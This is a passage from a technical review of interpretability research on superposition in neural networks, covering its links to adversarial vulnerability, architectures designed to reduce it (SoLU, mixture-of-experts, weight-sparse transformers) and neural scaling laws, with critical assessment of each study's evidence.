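An older explanation, from 2015, is that many small input changes add up, which doesn't depend on brittle patterns or superposition. Suppose a feature is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.01, so that its direction has length 1. Increasing every pixel by 0.01 raises the feature by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, as much as switching it fully on. The toy model omits the step from pixels to features because its inputs are already features, whereas an attack on an image classifier changes pixels.

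### Changing the amount of superposition

Gorton and Lewis, of the interpretability company Goodfire, repeated the toy experiment on 30 networks with 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions. They found a correlation of about 0.99 between features per dimension and vulnerability, though the algebra above suggests this is less impressive than it looks.

Less expectedly, vulnerability dropped when the networks arranged their features in antipodal pairs. Gorton and Lewis do not explain this drop. A likely reason is that a feature in such a pair interferes only with its opposite, and the ReLU removes that interference when the feature is absent.

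They varied the amount of superposition by changing how rare the features were, which also changed the test data. They argue that this should have hidden the trend rather than created it, because rarer features leave fewer active outputs for an attack to exploit.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) had more control in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (a retitled version of the paper that compared feature angles across networks). Their small networks received evidence for several classes and had to name the class with the most evidence. The correct answer can be calculated for any input, so they counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing the correct one. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network represented the classes in perpendicular directions, and none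 of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

When there were fewer dimensions than classes, attacks succeeded, and their form was predictable. The researchers derived the most effective alteration from the class directions and compared it with the alterations an automated search found. The cosine similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with 0 for random directions. When they forced one class to stay perpendicular to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change its inputs.

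They also tested the assumption about transfer. When the input features were independent, attacks on one network worked only 5% of the time on another trained on the same kind of data. This rose to 33% when the researchers correlated the features in pairs, and to 98% when they linked all the classes in a ring. Transfer was already known, but its dependence on correlations was a new finding, and Elhage and colleagues had named that condition three years earlier. The non-robust account does not explain the difference, since none of the three data sets contains brittle patterns. This is the most specific success of the adversarial prediction, though only in small synthetic networks.

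The evidence is weaker in image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers (transformers that read images) with a narrow layer just before the classification head, the final step that scores the classes. An attack that makes the network mistake a truck for a car also raises or lowers the scores of ships and horses. Stevinson and colleagues predicted these side effects from the overlaps between class directions and compared the predictions with the actual changes in scores.

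| Images | Classes | Dimensions in the narrow layer | Correlation between predicted and actual side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 2 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 20 | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 100 | 0.34 |

The pattern fits the theory, but part of the agreement in the first row may come from geometry alone, since an attack can move a two-dimensional activation in only a few ways. Networks without an artificially narrow layer behaved similarly. As stronger weight decay reduced the number of dimensions their activations used from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

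These experiments show that overlap in the head influences what an attack looks like, but not that it makes the network vulnerable. Shi and colleagues note that the robustness of the CIFAR-10 transformers stayed low and roughly flat as the layer narrowed. Giving every class its own dimension stopped attacks on the synthetic networks but not on the transformers. The attacks on the transformers may exploit superposition that remains in earlier layers, but nobody can yet remove it from those layers to find out. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

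### Training for robustness

Adversarial training tests the prediction in the other direction. In Gorton and Lewis's toy networks, it reduced the number of features per dimension at a given sparsity, and the robust networks had about half the average overlap between features that ordinary ones had. But many of the robust networks resisted attacks better than their level of superposition would suggest. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that robustness depends on how features are arranged as well as on the amount of superposition.

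Gorton and Lewis then compared versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that other researchers had trained on ImageNet to resist attacks of different strengths. They had no direct measure of superposition, so they trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the networks' activations. At a given sparsity, the SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately, which they take as a sign of less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, and argue that the hypothesis should gain credit for predicting something surprising even if someone later finds another explanation.

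The result has other possible explanations, though. A network whose activations vary in fewer directions is easier to reconstruct whether or not its features overlap. Under the non-robust account, we would also expect a robust network to have fewer features, because it drops the brittle ones. The result deserves some credit as an advance prediction about a real network, but it is weak evidence for either account over the other.

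A second test has a similar weakness. Gorton and Lewis expected attacks to activate extra features through interference. In the last stage of ResNet18, a strong attack raised the average number of active SAE features from 126 to 351, while a weaker one raised it only to 128. But an SAE may also need more features to describe any activation unlike those it was trained on.

Elimadi tried to connect the two accounts. Adversarial training made his toy networks drop features, which left fewer to pack together. To find out which ones, he made 30 of the 100 features strong and 70 weak, treating the weak ones as non-robust. The adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels he tested, whereas ordinary training kept all 100 features at the two highest levels.

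This result is neat but not surprising. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones and so largely determined the size of the alterations, which works out at about 1 or more. A weak feature never exceeded 0.2, so an attack could completely outweigh it. Elimadi also chose the sparsity levels from a range in which adversarially trained networks consistently dropped more features than ordinary ones, so finding the same result at every level adds little evidence. The weak features are non-robust only in the sense of being faint, unlike the brittle but useful patterns that the 2019 paper described in images.

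### When robust networks gain features

The main contrary result comes from Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They trained an SAE on a layer and calculated each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation. The effective number of features is then

F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

and F divided by the number of neurons is their measure of superposition. Four features with equal shares give F = 4, whereas shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give F ≈ 2.6. On toy networks the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values calculated directly from the weights.

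They applied adversarial training of several strengths to small networks and to ResNet-18, using images of digits, clothing and everyday objects. The effective number of features went up in some networks and down in others:

- With two classes to distinguish, it rose to as much as twice the original number. With ten classes, it fell by up to 60%.
- Single-layer networks with 8 hidden units lost features on every task, while those with 512 gained them even with ten classes.
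- In ResNet-18, early layers lost up to half of their features and the deepest layers gained up to four times as many. Narrowing the network weakened this pattern.

Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network with spare capacity adds features as a defense, while a network with limited capacity drops some. They call the universal reduction in features that they tested the original 2022 prediction. That prediction is stronger than anything Elhage and colleagues asserted, but the maximalist stance implies it, and the results count against it.

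These results do not rule out a role for superposition in vulnerability. The measure depends on how evenly the features are used as well as on how many there are. In the example above, F rises from 2.6 to 4 even though the network gains no features. The measure also does not capture the angles between features, which seem to affect robustness independently of their number. Bereska and colleagues recommend using it only for comparisons and acknowledge that it inherits the faults of SAEs. They could not explain some of their results, such as why some networks gained features under mild adversarial training and lost them under stronger training.

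Gorton and Lewis's ResNet18 result need not conflict with this. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the task may be hard enough that robust training reduces the number of features. But this is itself an after-the-fact explanation. Applying both measures to the same networks would test this explanation.

### Errors when concepts combine

If overlapping features interfere, a network should also make mistakes on ordinary inputs that combine them. The two-feature toy network, for example, makes errors only when both features are active. *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this idea to predict, before running a language model on combinations of concepts, which ones it would get wrong.

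They estimate a direction for each concept from activations on text that contains it, after subtracting the average activation on similar prompts. For each concept in a combination, they add up the absolute values of its direction's cosine similarities with the others and divide by the number of directions in the combination. The combination's interference score is the highest result, so two concepts whose directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3 score 0.15.

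They first trained small networks to carry out commands such as "jump twice", showing them between 4% and 80% of the possible commands. The networks did worse on commands with high scores, and ranking the commands by score beat a random ordering for every network. In large language models, the angles also predicted failures on questions that require two facts in sequence and on recalling facts in different languages. For example, they could compare the direction of a fact in English with the directions typical of Spanish, without asking the question in Spanish.

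This is a prediction about large language models, since the score is available before the test, but it only partly tests superposition. The directions are averages over text rather than known features, and two concepts may lie close together because they have similar meanings, not because the model has too few dimensions to separate them. Similarity alone could lead a model to confuse them. The score also counts every overlap as harmful, while Prieto and colleagues found that overlap between words that often appear together can help a network reconstruct them. Comparing familiar and unfamiliar combinations with the same score would show whether this also happens in language models.

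## Models built to have less superposition

Dictionary learning tries to recover the features of a finished model. Researchers can also change the model itself, so that superposition is less useful to it or harder to learn. Elhage and colleagues made three claims about this approach in September 2022, long before the Claude 3 Sonnet results:

- Researchers can get rid of superposition completely, because it begins at a sharp boundary.
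- Getting rid of it will have "a large performance cost" in a model with a fixed number of neurons.
- Mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their blocks of neurons on each token, should have less superposition.

### The reasoning in 2022

The toy networks could drop a feature, store it in superposition or give it its own dimension, and they seemed to switch abruptly between these options. From this, Elhage and colleagues inferred that every model may have a regime with no superposition. A penalty on hidden activations eliminated superposition in the toy networks by making them drop their less important features.

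The sharp boundary is weaker support for the claim than it seems. The toy networks crossed it when the experimenters changed how rare or important the features were, but the designers of a language model can't choose how rare features are in text. The claim could also be true without a sharp boundary, since superposition could fall to zero gradually.

The second claim follows from how rare many features of language are. Rare features can share neurons with little interference, so a model with n neurons might perform as well as one with kn neurons that gives each feature its own. Removing superposition would then be like shrinking the model by a factor of k. Elhage and colleagues gave no value for k, so it is hard to say what result would contradict "large". They expected the first small reduction in superposition to barely raise the loss, because training stops where a slight change in either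 direction makes almost no difference.

They then pointed out that the real limit is computation, not the number of neurons. An ordinary layer uses the same amount of computation on a neuron whether or not it is active, so it computes its neurons for German text even when the text is French. A mixture-of-experts layer could have eight blocks of 1,000 neurons and run one block per token, which would give it eight times as many neurons as an ordinary layer of 1,000 for about the same computation.

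In the extreme case, a model would use compute only for active neurons. Suppose five unrelated features are each active on 1% of tokens. One shared neuron would be active on 4.9% of tokens, while five separate neurons would be active on 1% each, or 5% in total. Sharing reduces activity by only 0.1 percentage points, all from tokens where two features occur together and interfere. Superposition is useful because features are active less often than neurons, and a mixture-of-experts model already exploits part of that difference. Elhage and colleagues thought the extreme case was probably too optimistic but that mixture-of-experts models should still have less superposition.

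### SoLU and the cost of cleaner neurons

Anthropic's researchers already had some evidence about the cost when they wrote the second claim. Eleven weeks earlier, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, had replaced the activation function in the MLP layers of language models with

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with most of the total going to the largest numbers. SoLU multiplies each number by its share, so it preserves a pattern concentrated in one neuron and shrinks a pattern spread over many. For example, it turns (4, 0, 0, 0) into roughly (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) into (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼).

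In preliminary experiments, the neurons in SoLU models seemed much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and larger models lost more performance. The team then added a LayerNorm step, which subtracts the average of a list of numbers and divides by their standard deviation. With this change, SoLU models with up to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

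The raters looked at text that strongly activated each neuron, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and marked it interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models of 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of ordinary neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons passed. At 64 layers, the figures were 33% and 42%. With 60 neurons rated from each model, the 64-layer difference is about five neurons, which could easily be due to chance.

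The team suspected that LayerNorm had restored performance partly by letting superposition back in. For example, SoLU turns the spread-out pattern (1, 1, 0, 0) into about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) and the stronger pattern (4, 4, 0, 0) into about (1.96, 1.96, 0, 0). LayerNorm then turns both into (1, 1, −1, −1), which makes the weak pattern as strong as the other. One researcher, who was not blind to which examples were which, sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", and found many more unrelated weak activations after LayerNorm than before it.

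Performance fell when SoLU made superposition harder and recovered when LayerNorm let the network use it again. Elhage and colleagues considered this the first real, though circumstantial, evidence for preferring superposition to other explanations of polysemantic neurons. However, they had originally added LayerNorm to fix possible problems with activation scale and training. SoLU shrinks any activity spread across many neurons, which could harm training whether or not the network has more features than neurons. Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about the ratings, which covered only each neuron's strongest activations.

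The September 2022 claim that removing superposition hurts performance is therefore an after-the-fact explanation of a result the group already had from language models. The June paper gives the same reasoning, but it presents it alongside the result. SoLU didn't remove superposition completely, so the 30–50% figure doesn't estimate the full performance loss from removing it.

### Cleaner toy networks at no cost

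In November 2022, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger reported in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* that they could make toy networks more monosemantic without increasing the loss. A monosemantic neuron responds to a single feature. Training can end at different local minima, which are settings of the weights that no small change improves. The more monosemantic minima had moderately negative biases, and the researchers used this to build highly monosemantic networks, although some polysemantic neurons remained. Schiefer was also an author of the toy-model paper.

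This suggests that some polysemanticity gives a network no advantage and results from where training ends up, much as Lecomte and colleagues later argued. Removing that part should not hurt performance, so the claim that removing polysemanticity hurts performance can only apply to the rest. Jermyn and colleagues also found that more neurons per layer made the networks more monosemantic but increased the computation. This fits the 2022 argument that how much efficiency a network loses by having monosemantic neurons depends on whether one counts neurons or computation, but the evidence comes only from toy networks.

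### Mixture-of-experts models

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, October 2025) extended the toy model to this design. Each expert is a small version of the 2022 network, and a router trained along with the experts chooses which of them process each input. In the paper's first example, an ordinary network with 6 hidden dimensions represented 10 of 20 features, while a network with three 2-dimensional experts, only one active at a time, represented 8. Features can interfere only with other features in the same expert.

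They then gave 100 features to four networks, each with 20 hidden dimensions in total. One was an ordinary network, and the others had 4, 10 or 20 experts. The ordinary network had the most features per dimension, and this ratio fell as the number of experts rose. The ordinary network had a consistently lower loss, by roughly 0.03 to 0.08, though the networks with more experts came close.

This tests the 2022 prediction but not the reasoning behind it. Elhage and colleagues expected mixture-of-experts models to have less superposition because they can have more neurons for the same amount of computation. Here every network had the same total number of dimensions, so the mixture-of-experts networks had no extra room for features. They had less superposition because they represented fewer features, which raised their loss.

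In other experiments, Chaudhari and colleagues came closer to the original argument by keeping the active part of the network the same size and adding experts. The added experts generally had less superposition than the ordinary network. The sharp boundaries of 2022 appeared in every ordinary network, but with several experts the changes were mostly gradual. This weakens the first claim, because the sharp boundary is what made Elhage and colleagues hopeful, and the design they used to illustrate how one might build competitive models without superposition doesn't reliably have one.

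In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) compared mixture-of-experts language models with ordinary ones, 12 in all, on 58 concepts such as parts of speech, LaTeX and types of code. They trained probes that could use only k neurons, with k ranging from 1 to 64. If a probe can detect a concept from a single neuron, that neuron tracks the concept closely, whereas a probe that needs dozens suggests that the concept is spread across many neurons. For each concept, they kept the result from the best layer of an ordinary model and the best expert of a mixture-of-experts model.

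The probes on experts often came close to their best score with one neuron, and the gap between the two designs was largest when probes used only one. OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters on each token, scored higher than an ordinary model from the same family that uses all 7 billion of its parameters. Mixtral, which runs a quarter of its experts at a time, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs about 6%, but these models come from different developers and differ in many other ways.

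Two features of the method favour the experts. A mixture-of-experts model has many experts in each layer, so choosing the best one gives more chances of finding a good neuron. The researchers also tested each expert only on the tokens that the router had sent to it. They started with equal numbers of tokens with and without the concept, but a router that sends LaTeX to one expert could make that expert's sample unbalanced. The F1 score they used combines the share of a probe's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. A probe that always predicts the concept has an F1 score of 0.67 on a balanced sample but 0.95 on a sample where 90% of the tokens have the concept. If the filtered samples were unbalanced, some of the near-perfect scores could reflect the router rather than the neurons.

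Herbst and colleagues set out to test whether routing reduces superposition in real models, and cite the 2022 paper as one source of the idea. Subject to the doubts about the probes, their results confirm that expert neurons are less polysemantic. The results don't establish that the models have less superposition, which would require comparing the number of features with the number of dimensions. Less polysemantic neurons would also be expected if the cause were accidental overlap, which would become less common with more neurons. The probes covered only neurons inside the experts. Features could be as crowded as before in the residual stream, which all the experts share.

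Elhage and colleagues also suggested in 2022 that superposition might explain why mixture-of-experts models had "not proven more effective for capabilities", since ordinary models could already get much of the benefit by packing features together. In 2026, Herbst and colleagues described the design as the dominant way to scale language models. The superposition account doesn't rule that out, because the design may still save computation. But the theory had seemed to explain a disappointment that turned out to be temporary, which illustrates how easily it can fit whatever people currently believe.

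### Weight-sparse transformers

In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried a more drastic change in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code, and after every training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with few connections can't easily take part in many unrelated computations, and the model has less opportunity to spread a concept over many neurons.

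They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of neurons and other units that could perform it, with all other units frozen at their average values. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same loss on the training data. One circuit for quotation marks had 12 units and 9 connections. Disabling only the units in the circuits severely harmed performance.

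One circuit also led to a successful prediction about the model's behaviour. The model determines how to close a nested list in Python by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close the list incorrectly. Long lists did cause this error, and they could cause it in ordinary models of similar ability too. The researchers based the prediction on the circuit and did not use the geometry of superposition, but they could read the circuit because they had made the model sparse.

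The drawbacks were much greater than with SoLU. With the number of parameters fixed, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the model less capable. Making the model larger improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and the researchers think they are unlikely ever to match the capability of frontier models.

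These figures don't measure how much efficiency a model loses when superposition is removed, because forcing weights to zero is a much stronger restriction than giving each feature its own neuron, and some of the loss comes from hardware and training methods. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations per second on its units for dense tables of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on its other units, which must handle the work when the non-zero weights are scattered irregularly. The results show a weakness in the argument that computation is the real constraint, because skipping unnecessary calculations saves money only if the hardware can skip them in large blocks, as it can with experts.

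The 2022 claim that researchers can remove superposition completely remains unconfirmed in language models. Some units in the sparse models were still polysemantic, especially in circuits for harder tasks. Gao and colleagues suggest that a small amount of superposition among a few units may always be useful to a model, or that much wider models might eliminate it. If the first suggestion is right, the 2022 claim is wrong for models of this kind. They cite the superposition hypothesis as a motive for their work, but did not set out to test the claims about a sharp boundary or about cost.

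A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines single weights instead of circuits. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights could be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models, including the small Pythia-70M. This supports the view that sparse models are easier to interpret, but it doesn't show how many features they represent.

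Elhage and colleagues had also hoped that a model without superposition, even a weak one, could serve as a reference for studying ordinary models, whose true features nobody knows. Gao and colleagues took a first step by training a sparse model together with "bridges", small networks that translate its activations into those of an ordinary model and back. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark. They also took Python code ending in "return True", which a new line should follow, and shifted a signal towards its value for "while True", which a colon should follow. The ordinary model became more likely to produce a colon, though the effect was weaker. Gao and colleagues propose using such pairs to study superposition in ordinary models, but so far they have only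 shown that some edits carry over.

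## Loss, width and the growth of models

If superposition disappeared as ordinary models grew, nobody would need to redesign models to avoid it. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues left open whether superposition would go away with scale, stay constant or increase. Their toy model suggests that the answer depends on how many features there are. If only 100,000 features were worth representing, a model with 100,000 dimensions could give each its own orthogonal direction. If larger models keep learning rarer features, superposition might never go away.

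In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) proposed superposition as an explanation for neural scaling laws, the finding that loss falls as a power of model size. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token. If the exponent is a, doubling the model's size divides the loss, or the part of it that size can reduce, by 2ᵃ.

### Why doubling the width halves the interference

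Two random directions u and v of length 1 in a space of m dimensions have a squared overlap of 1/m on average. If we rotate the axes so that v lies along the first one, the overlap u·v stays the same and equals the first coordinate of u. The squares of u's m coordinates add up to 1, and because u is random, each square has the same average, 1/m.

The mean squared overlap is 0.001 at a width of 1,000 and 0.0005 at a width of 2,000. The overlap itself shrinks only by a factor of about 1.4, but the toy model's loss uses squared errors, so doubling the width should halve the loss from interference.

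When there are many more features than dimensions, training can change which features overlap, but it can't reduce the total squared overlap much below that of random directions. The Welch bound states that the mean squared overlap of ν directions in m dimensions is at least (ν − m)/(m(ν − 1)). For 50,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, this minimum is 0.00098, only 2% below the 0.001 expected for random directions.

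### Weak and strong superposition

Liu and colleagues changed the 2022 toy model so that every feature is equally important but some occur more often. They used weight decay to control the amount of superposition. Positive weight decay shrinks the feature directions, and the network keeps only the most frequent features. Negative weight decay pulls each direction towards length 1, so the network represents every feature.

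In the ideal case of weak superposition, a network of width m gives the m most frequent features perpendicular directions and drops the rest, so there is no superposition. The loss is then proportional to the total frequency of the dropped features. If the frequency of the ith most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, and the list of features is very long, this total falls as 1/m^(α−1). Doubling the width reduces the loss by 29% if α is 1.5 and by 13% if α is 1.2. The loss doesn't follow a power law if the frequencies don't.

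Under strong superposition, the network represents every feature and the loss comes from overlaps between them. Liu and colleagues trained networks with 10,240 features and between 8 and 1,024 dimensions on three kinds of data. The fitted exponents were 1.01 ± 0.05 when feature frequencies fell exponentially with rank, 1.0 ± 0.1 when they followed a power law, and 0.89 ± 0.05 when they fell linearly. Changing how many features were active at once changed the size of the loss but not the exponent.

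The 1/m rule holds for a broad range of frequencies, but not all. When a few features are much more common than the rest, the network gives them more room, and the exponent rises above 1. Liu and colleagues suggest that it approaches 2(α − 1), which is greater than 1 when α is above 1.5. They could not solve the model exactly, so they based their argument on a simplified picture of the feature directions.

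### Four families of language models

Liu and colleagues applied the theory to language models by treating each token as a feature. The language-model head contains one vector per token, and a token's score depends on how far the final activation points along its vector. They examined four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters.

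They measured three things:

- The token vectors. Every token had a vector of non-zero length, which they took as evidence of strong superposition. The mean squared overlap between vectors fell roughly as 1/m, but the data were too noisy for them to fit a line.
- The token frequencies. These followed a power law with α close to 1, inside the range where the toy networks obeyed the 1/m rule.
- The loss on four collections of text. They fitted it with C/mᵃ plus a constant, using the same C and a for every model and a separate constant for each combination of family and text collection. This makes 18 adjustable numbers. The exponent a came out at 0.91 ± 0.04.

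They also compared their result with the Chinchilla scaling law, from a 2022 study of how best to divide computation between model size and training data. In a later reanalysis of that study, the loss fell with the number of parameters at an exponent of 0.35 ± 0.02. The number of parameters in the Chinchilla models grew as the width m to the power 2.52 ± 0.03. Multiplying the two exponents gives 0.88 ± 0.06, the exponent at which the loss fell with width.

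Both figures are close to 1, but each is about two error margins below it. The theory also predicts 1 only for the part of the loss that comes from interference. The larger models were deeper as well as wider, so the fit can't separate the effects of width and depth. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that designers probably balance width and depth, in which case both parts of the loss would shrink at a similar rate.

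### What was new in 2025

Jared Kaplan and colleagues described power-law scaling of language models in 2020, and other researchers had seen similar curves in deep learning by 2017. Liu and colleagues set out to explain this scaling, so it can't count as use-novel for their theory. The table lists it separately from their other findings, and the last column is a judgement about the rival accounts.

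| Finding | Known before 2025? | Needed to build the theory? | Expected on other accounts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss falls as a power law with model size | Yes | It was the problem to be solved | Yes |
| Squared overlaps of token vectors fall roughly as 1/m | Apparently not | No | Yes, if the vectors stay close to random |
| Loss falls with width at an exponent near 1 | Not stated, but published figures implied it | No | Yes, on some |
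| The exponent stays near 1 for three kinds of feature frequencies | No | No | Not if scaling comes from the data |

The exponent in width has the best claim to use-novelty among the facts about language models. Anyone could have calculated 0.88 from published figures, but the derivation of 1/m doesn't use those figures and has no adjustable constant. The theory does involve a choice between weak and strong superposition, but Liu and colleagues based it on the token vectors and token frequencies, not on the loss.

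The overlaps are less impressive than they look, because random vectors also have a mean squared overlap of 1/m and networks start training with random vectors. In *Representational Capacity*, Guha (2026) found that in many models the vectors for input tokens stay close to their random starting arrangement. The overlaps could still have differed from 1/m, because Guha also found models whose token vectors mostly point in similar directions, with average cosine similarities typically between 0.1 and 0.9. An average of 0.1 implies a mean squared overlap of at least 0.01, which is ten times the random value at a width of 1,000.

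Liu and colleagues call their use of tokens as features a "naive mapping". This mapping makes superposition in the head almost unavoidable, since a model designed with 50,000 tokens and 4,000 dimensions can't give each token a perpendicular vector. Finding overlaps there doesn't show that the model also represents other features, such as those for the Golden Gate Bridge or errors in code, in superposition.

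None of the four findings is an advance prediction by the dating rule used here. Liu and colleagues published their claim that superposition produces 1/m scaling at the same time as their tests of it, a year after the Claude 3 Sonnet results. Elhage and colleagues raised the question of scale in 2022 but did not link superposition to scaling laws.

### Other routes to a power law

The most common explanation of scaling laws is that the data contains many skills or facts to learn, their usefulness follows a power law, and larger models learn more of them. The weak superposition regime gives the same result. These theories can match any exponent by assuming a suitable distribution of skills, so they are harder to test unless somebody measures the distribution.

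If tokens are the right features, their frequencies favour the strong regime over this alternative. With α equal to 1 and 50,000 tokens, a model that dropped rare tokens would have a loss proportional to ln(50,000/m). Doubling the width from 1,000 to 2,000 would reduce that loss by only 18%, compared with the near-halving that Liu and colleagues fitted. The data-based theories could still hold if the relevant skills are not tokens and have a steeper distribution.

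Another theory gives an exponent of exactly 1 without superposition. If many parameters each do the same job with independent errors, averaging over them divides the squared error by their number. Liu and colleagues reply that this applies to models with more parameters than they need, which may not describe language models. The reply is reasonable, but the exponent alone still can't show whether overlap or averaging is the cause.

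A second toy model suggests that the exponent is also less fixed than the 2025 paper implies. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026), the final loss of networks with 32 to 512 dimensions fell with width at an exponent of 1.30 ± 0.01. The paper presents this as close agreement with Liu and colleagues, but 1.30 is about 30 error margins from an exponent of 1, and it means that doubling the width cuts the loss by 59% rather than 50%.

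Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, later extended the theory to training time and depth. They write the loss as

L = c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀

where τ is a measure of training time, m is the width, ℓ is the number of layers, and L₀ is the part that no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable. On this account, the exponents are the same for all current language models, and the data and architecture affect only the coefficients c. Superposition explains the width term. The depth term comes from averaging errors across layers, and the time term from the softmax function.

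They fitted this formula to the Pythia and Chinchilla models with the exponents fixed in advance, and it matched well. They describe the Pythia evidence on width and depth as less conclusive because those models cover a narrow range of sizes. For Chinchilla, they left out the models trained on too little data, which clearly did not follow the formula. A third family, Farseer, fits the combined formula for model size, but its width and depth grow in exact proportion, so they couldn't use it to test the width term separately. These tests came after the 1/m claim was on record, but mostly used models that other researchers had already built and measured.

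A fixed exponent for width is a stronger claim than Liu and colleagues made in 2025, when they allowed the exponent to rise for skewed frequencies, and it makes the theory easier to refute. The clearest test would be to train models that differ only in width, with enough training for each, and compare the measured exponent with 1.

### Partial and full representation

Liu and colleagues used weight decay to put their toy networks into one regime or the other. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, removed that control and studied how networks behave as they get wider. They gave networks of different widths 10,000 equally common features, with an average of 50 active in each input.

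Narrow networks represented some features and dropped others, although all the features were alike. Even the narrowest networks were in superposition. As the width increased, the networks represented more features, until every feature had a direction.

The transition comes from comparing two costs. Dropping a feature costs the same at any width, whereas representing it adds interference, which shrinks as the network gets wider. If E features are active on average out of n, the costs balance at a width of the order of

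m* ~ E·log(n/E)

For 50 active features out of 10,000, this formula gives about 265 dimensions, up to a constant. It matches the compressed-sensing bound that Elhage and colleagues used in 2022 to estimate how many features fit. Increasing the total number of features a thousandfold, with 50 still active, would multiply the critical width by only about 2.3.

Below the critical width, the loss falls slowly as the network gets wider. The 1/m rule of 2025 holds only above that width, so it describes only part of the curve. Making some features more common than others moves the transition to a larger width but lowers the loss.

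These results answer the 2022 question for a fixed list of features. The number of features per dimension rises until about the critical width and then falls, because the network already represents every feature. A network that represents all 10,000 features has ten per dimension at a width of 1,000 and five at 2,000. This result applies to the toy model, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether it extends to other architectures. They suggest that researchers could eventually use the transition to estimate the number of features in language from how the loss changes with width.

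### How many directions fit

Estimates of a model's capacity depend on how it reads its features. Shi and colleagues explain that a single linear map needs a width almost proportional to the square of the number of active features to recover every possible combination of them. Methods that search for the sparsest explanation of an activation need a width roughly proportional to the number of active features. Computing new features can also require more width than storing them.

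Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, showed that linear reading does much better if it only has to succeed for a typical combination. For n random directions, k active features of strength at most 1 and no other noise, a width of

m ≥ (2k/ε²)·ln(2n/δ)

keeps every error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. With 50 active features, an allowed error of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, a million features need about 7,600 dimensions and a billion need about 10,400. Doubling the number of active features, by contrast, doubles the required width. The formula gives a width that is enough, not the smallest that would work, but it suggests that what limits a wide model is how many features it uses at once more than how many it knows. Vompa adds that language models could in principle read features by nonlinear methods and so pack them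 more densely than an ordinary sparse autoencoder can recover.

Guha tried to calculate capacity for actual models. The estimate starts from the overlap ε that a model seems to tolerate between unrelated directions, which Guha sets at two standard deviations above the average similarity of the model's token embeddings. For Llama 2 7B, an open model with 4,096 dimensions, this is 0.0645. Guha then optimised sets of up to 32,000 vectors to overlap as little as possible and found that their number fits

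k ≤ m·exp(mε²/C)

with C of about 1.29. A more flexible version of the formula gives about 40 million directions for Llama 2 7B.

That figure is very uncertain. Both formulas fit the optimised vectors well, but the simpler one above gives about 2 billion for the same model. They differ this much because 40 million is more than a thousand times beyond the range that Guha tested. The estimate is even more sensitive to ε. At a width of 8,192, raising ε from 0.05 to 0.09 raises the estimate from 240 million to 200 trillion. The formula also assumes that no pair of directions overlaps by more than ε, whereas in a bell-shaped distribution of overlaps about 2% of pairs exceed Guha's threshold. Guha recommends using the figures only to compare models, and points out that room for 40 million features doesn't mean that a model has learned that many.

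### Does superposition fade in larger models?

Some evidence suggests that features overlap less in larger models. Among models wide enough for the estimate to make sense, Guha found that larger ones tended to tolerate less overlap, although few had more than 6,000 dimensions. *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) used kurtosis to measure how strongly stored pieces of knowledge overlap, with higher values meaning less overlap. Across eight models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 families, kurtosis tended to rise with size, but the larger Llama-2 models showed signs of stronger superposition.

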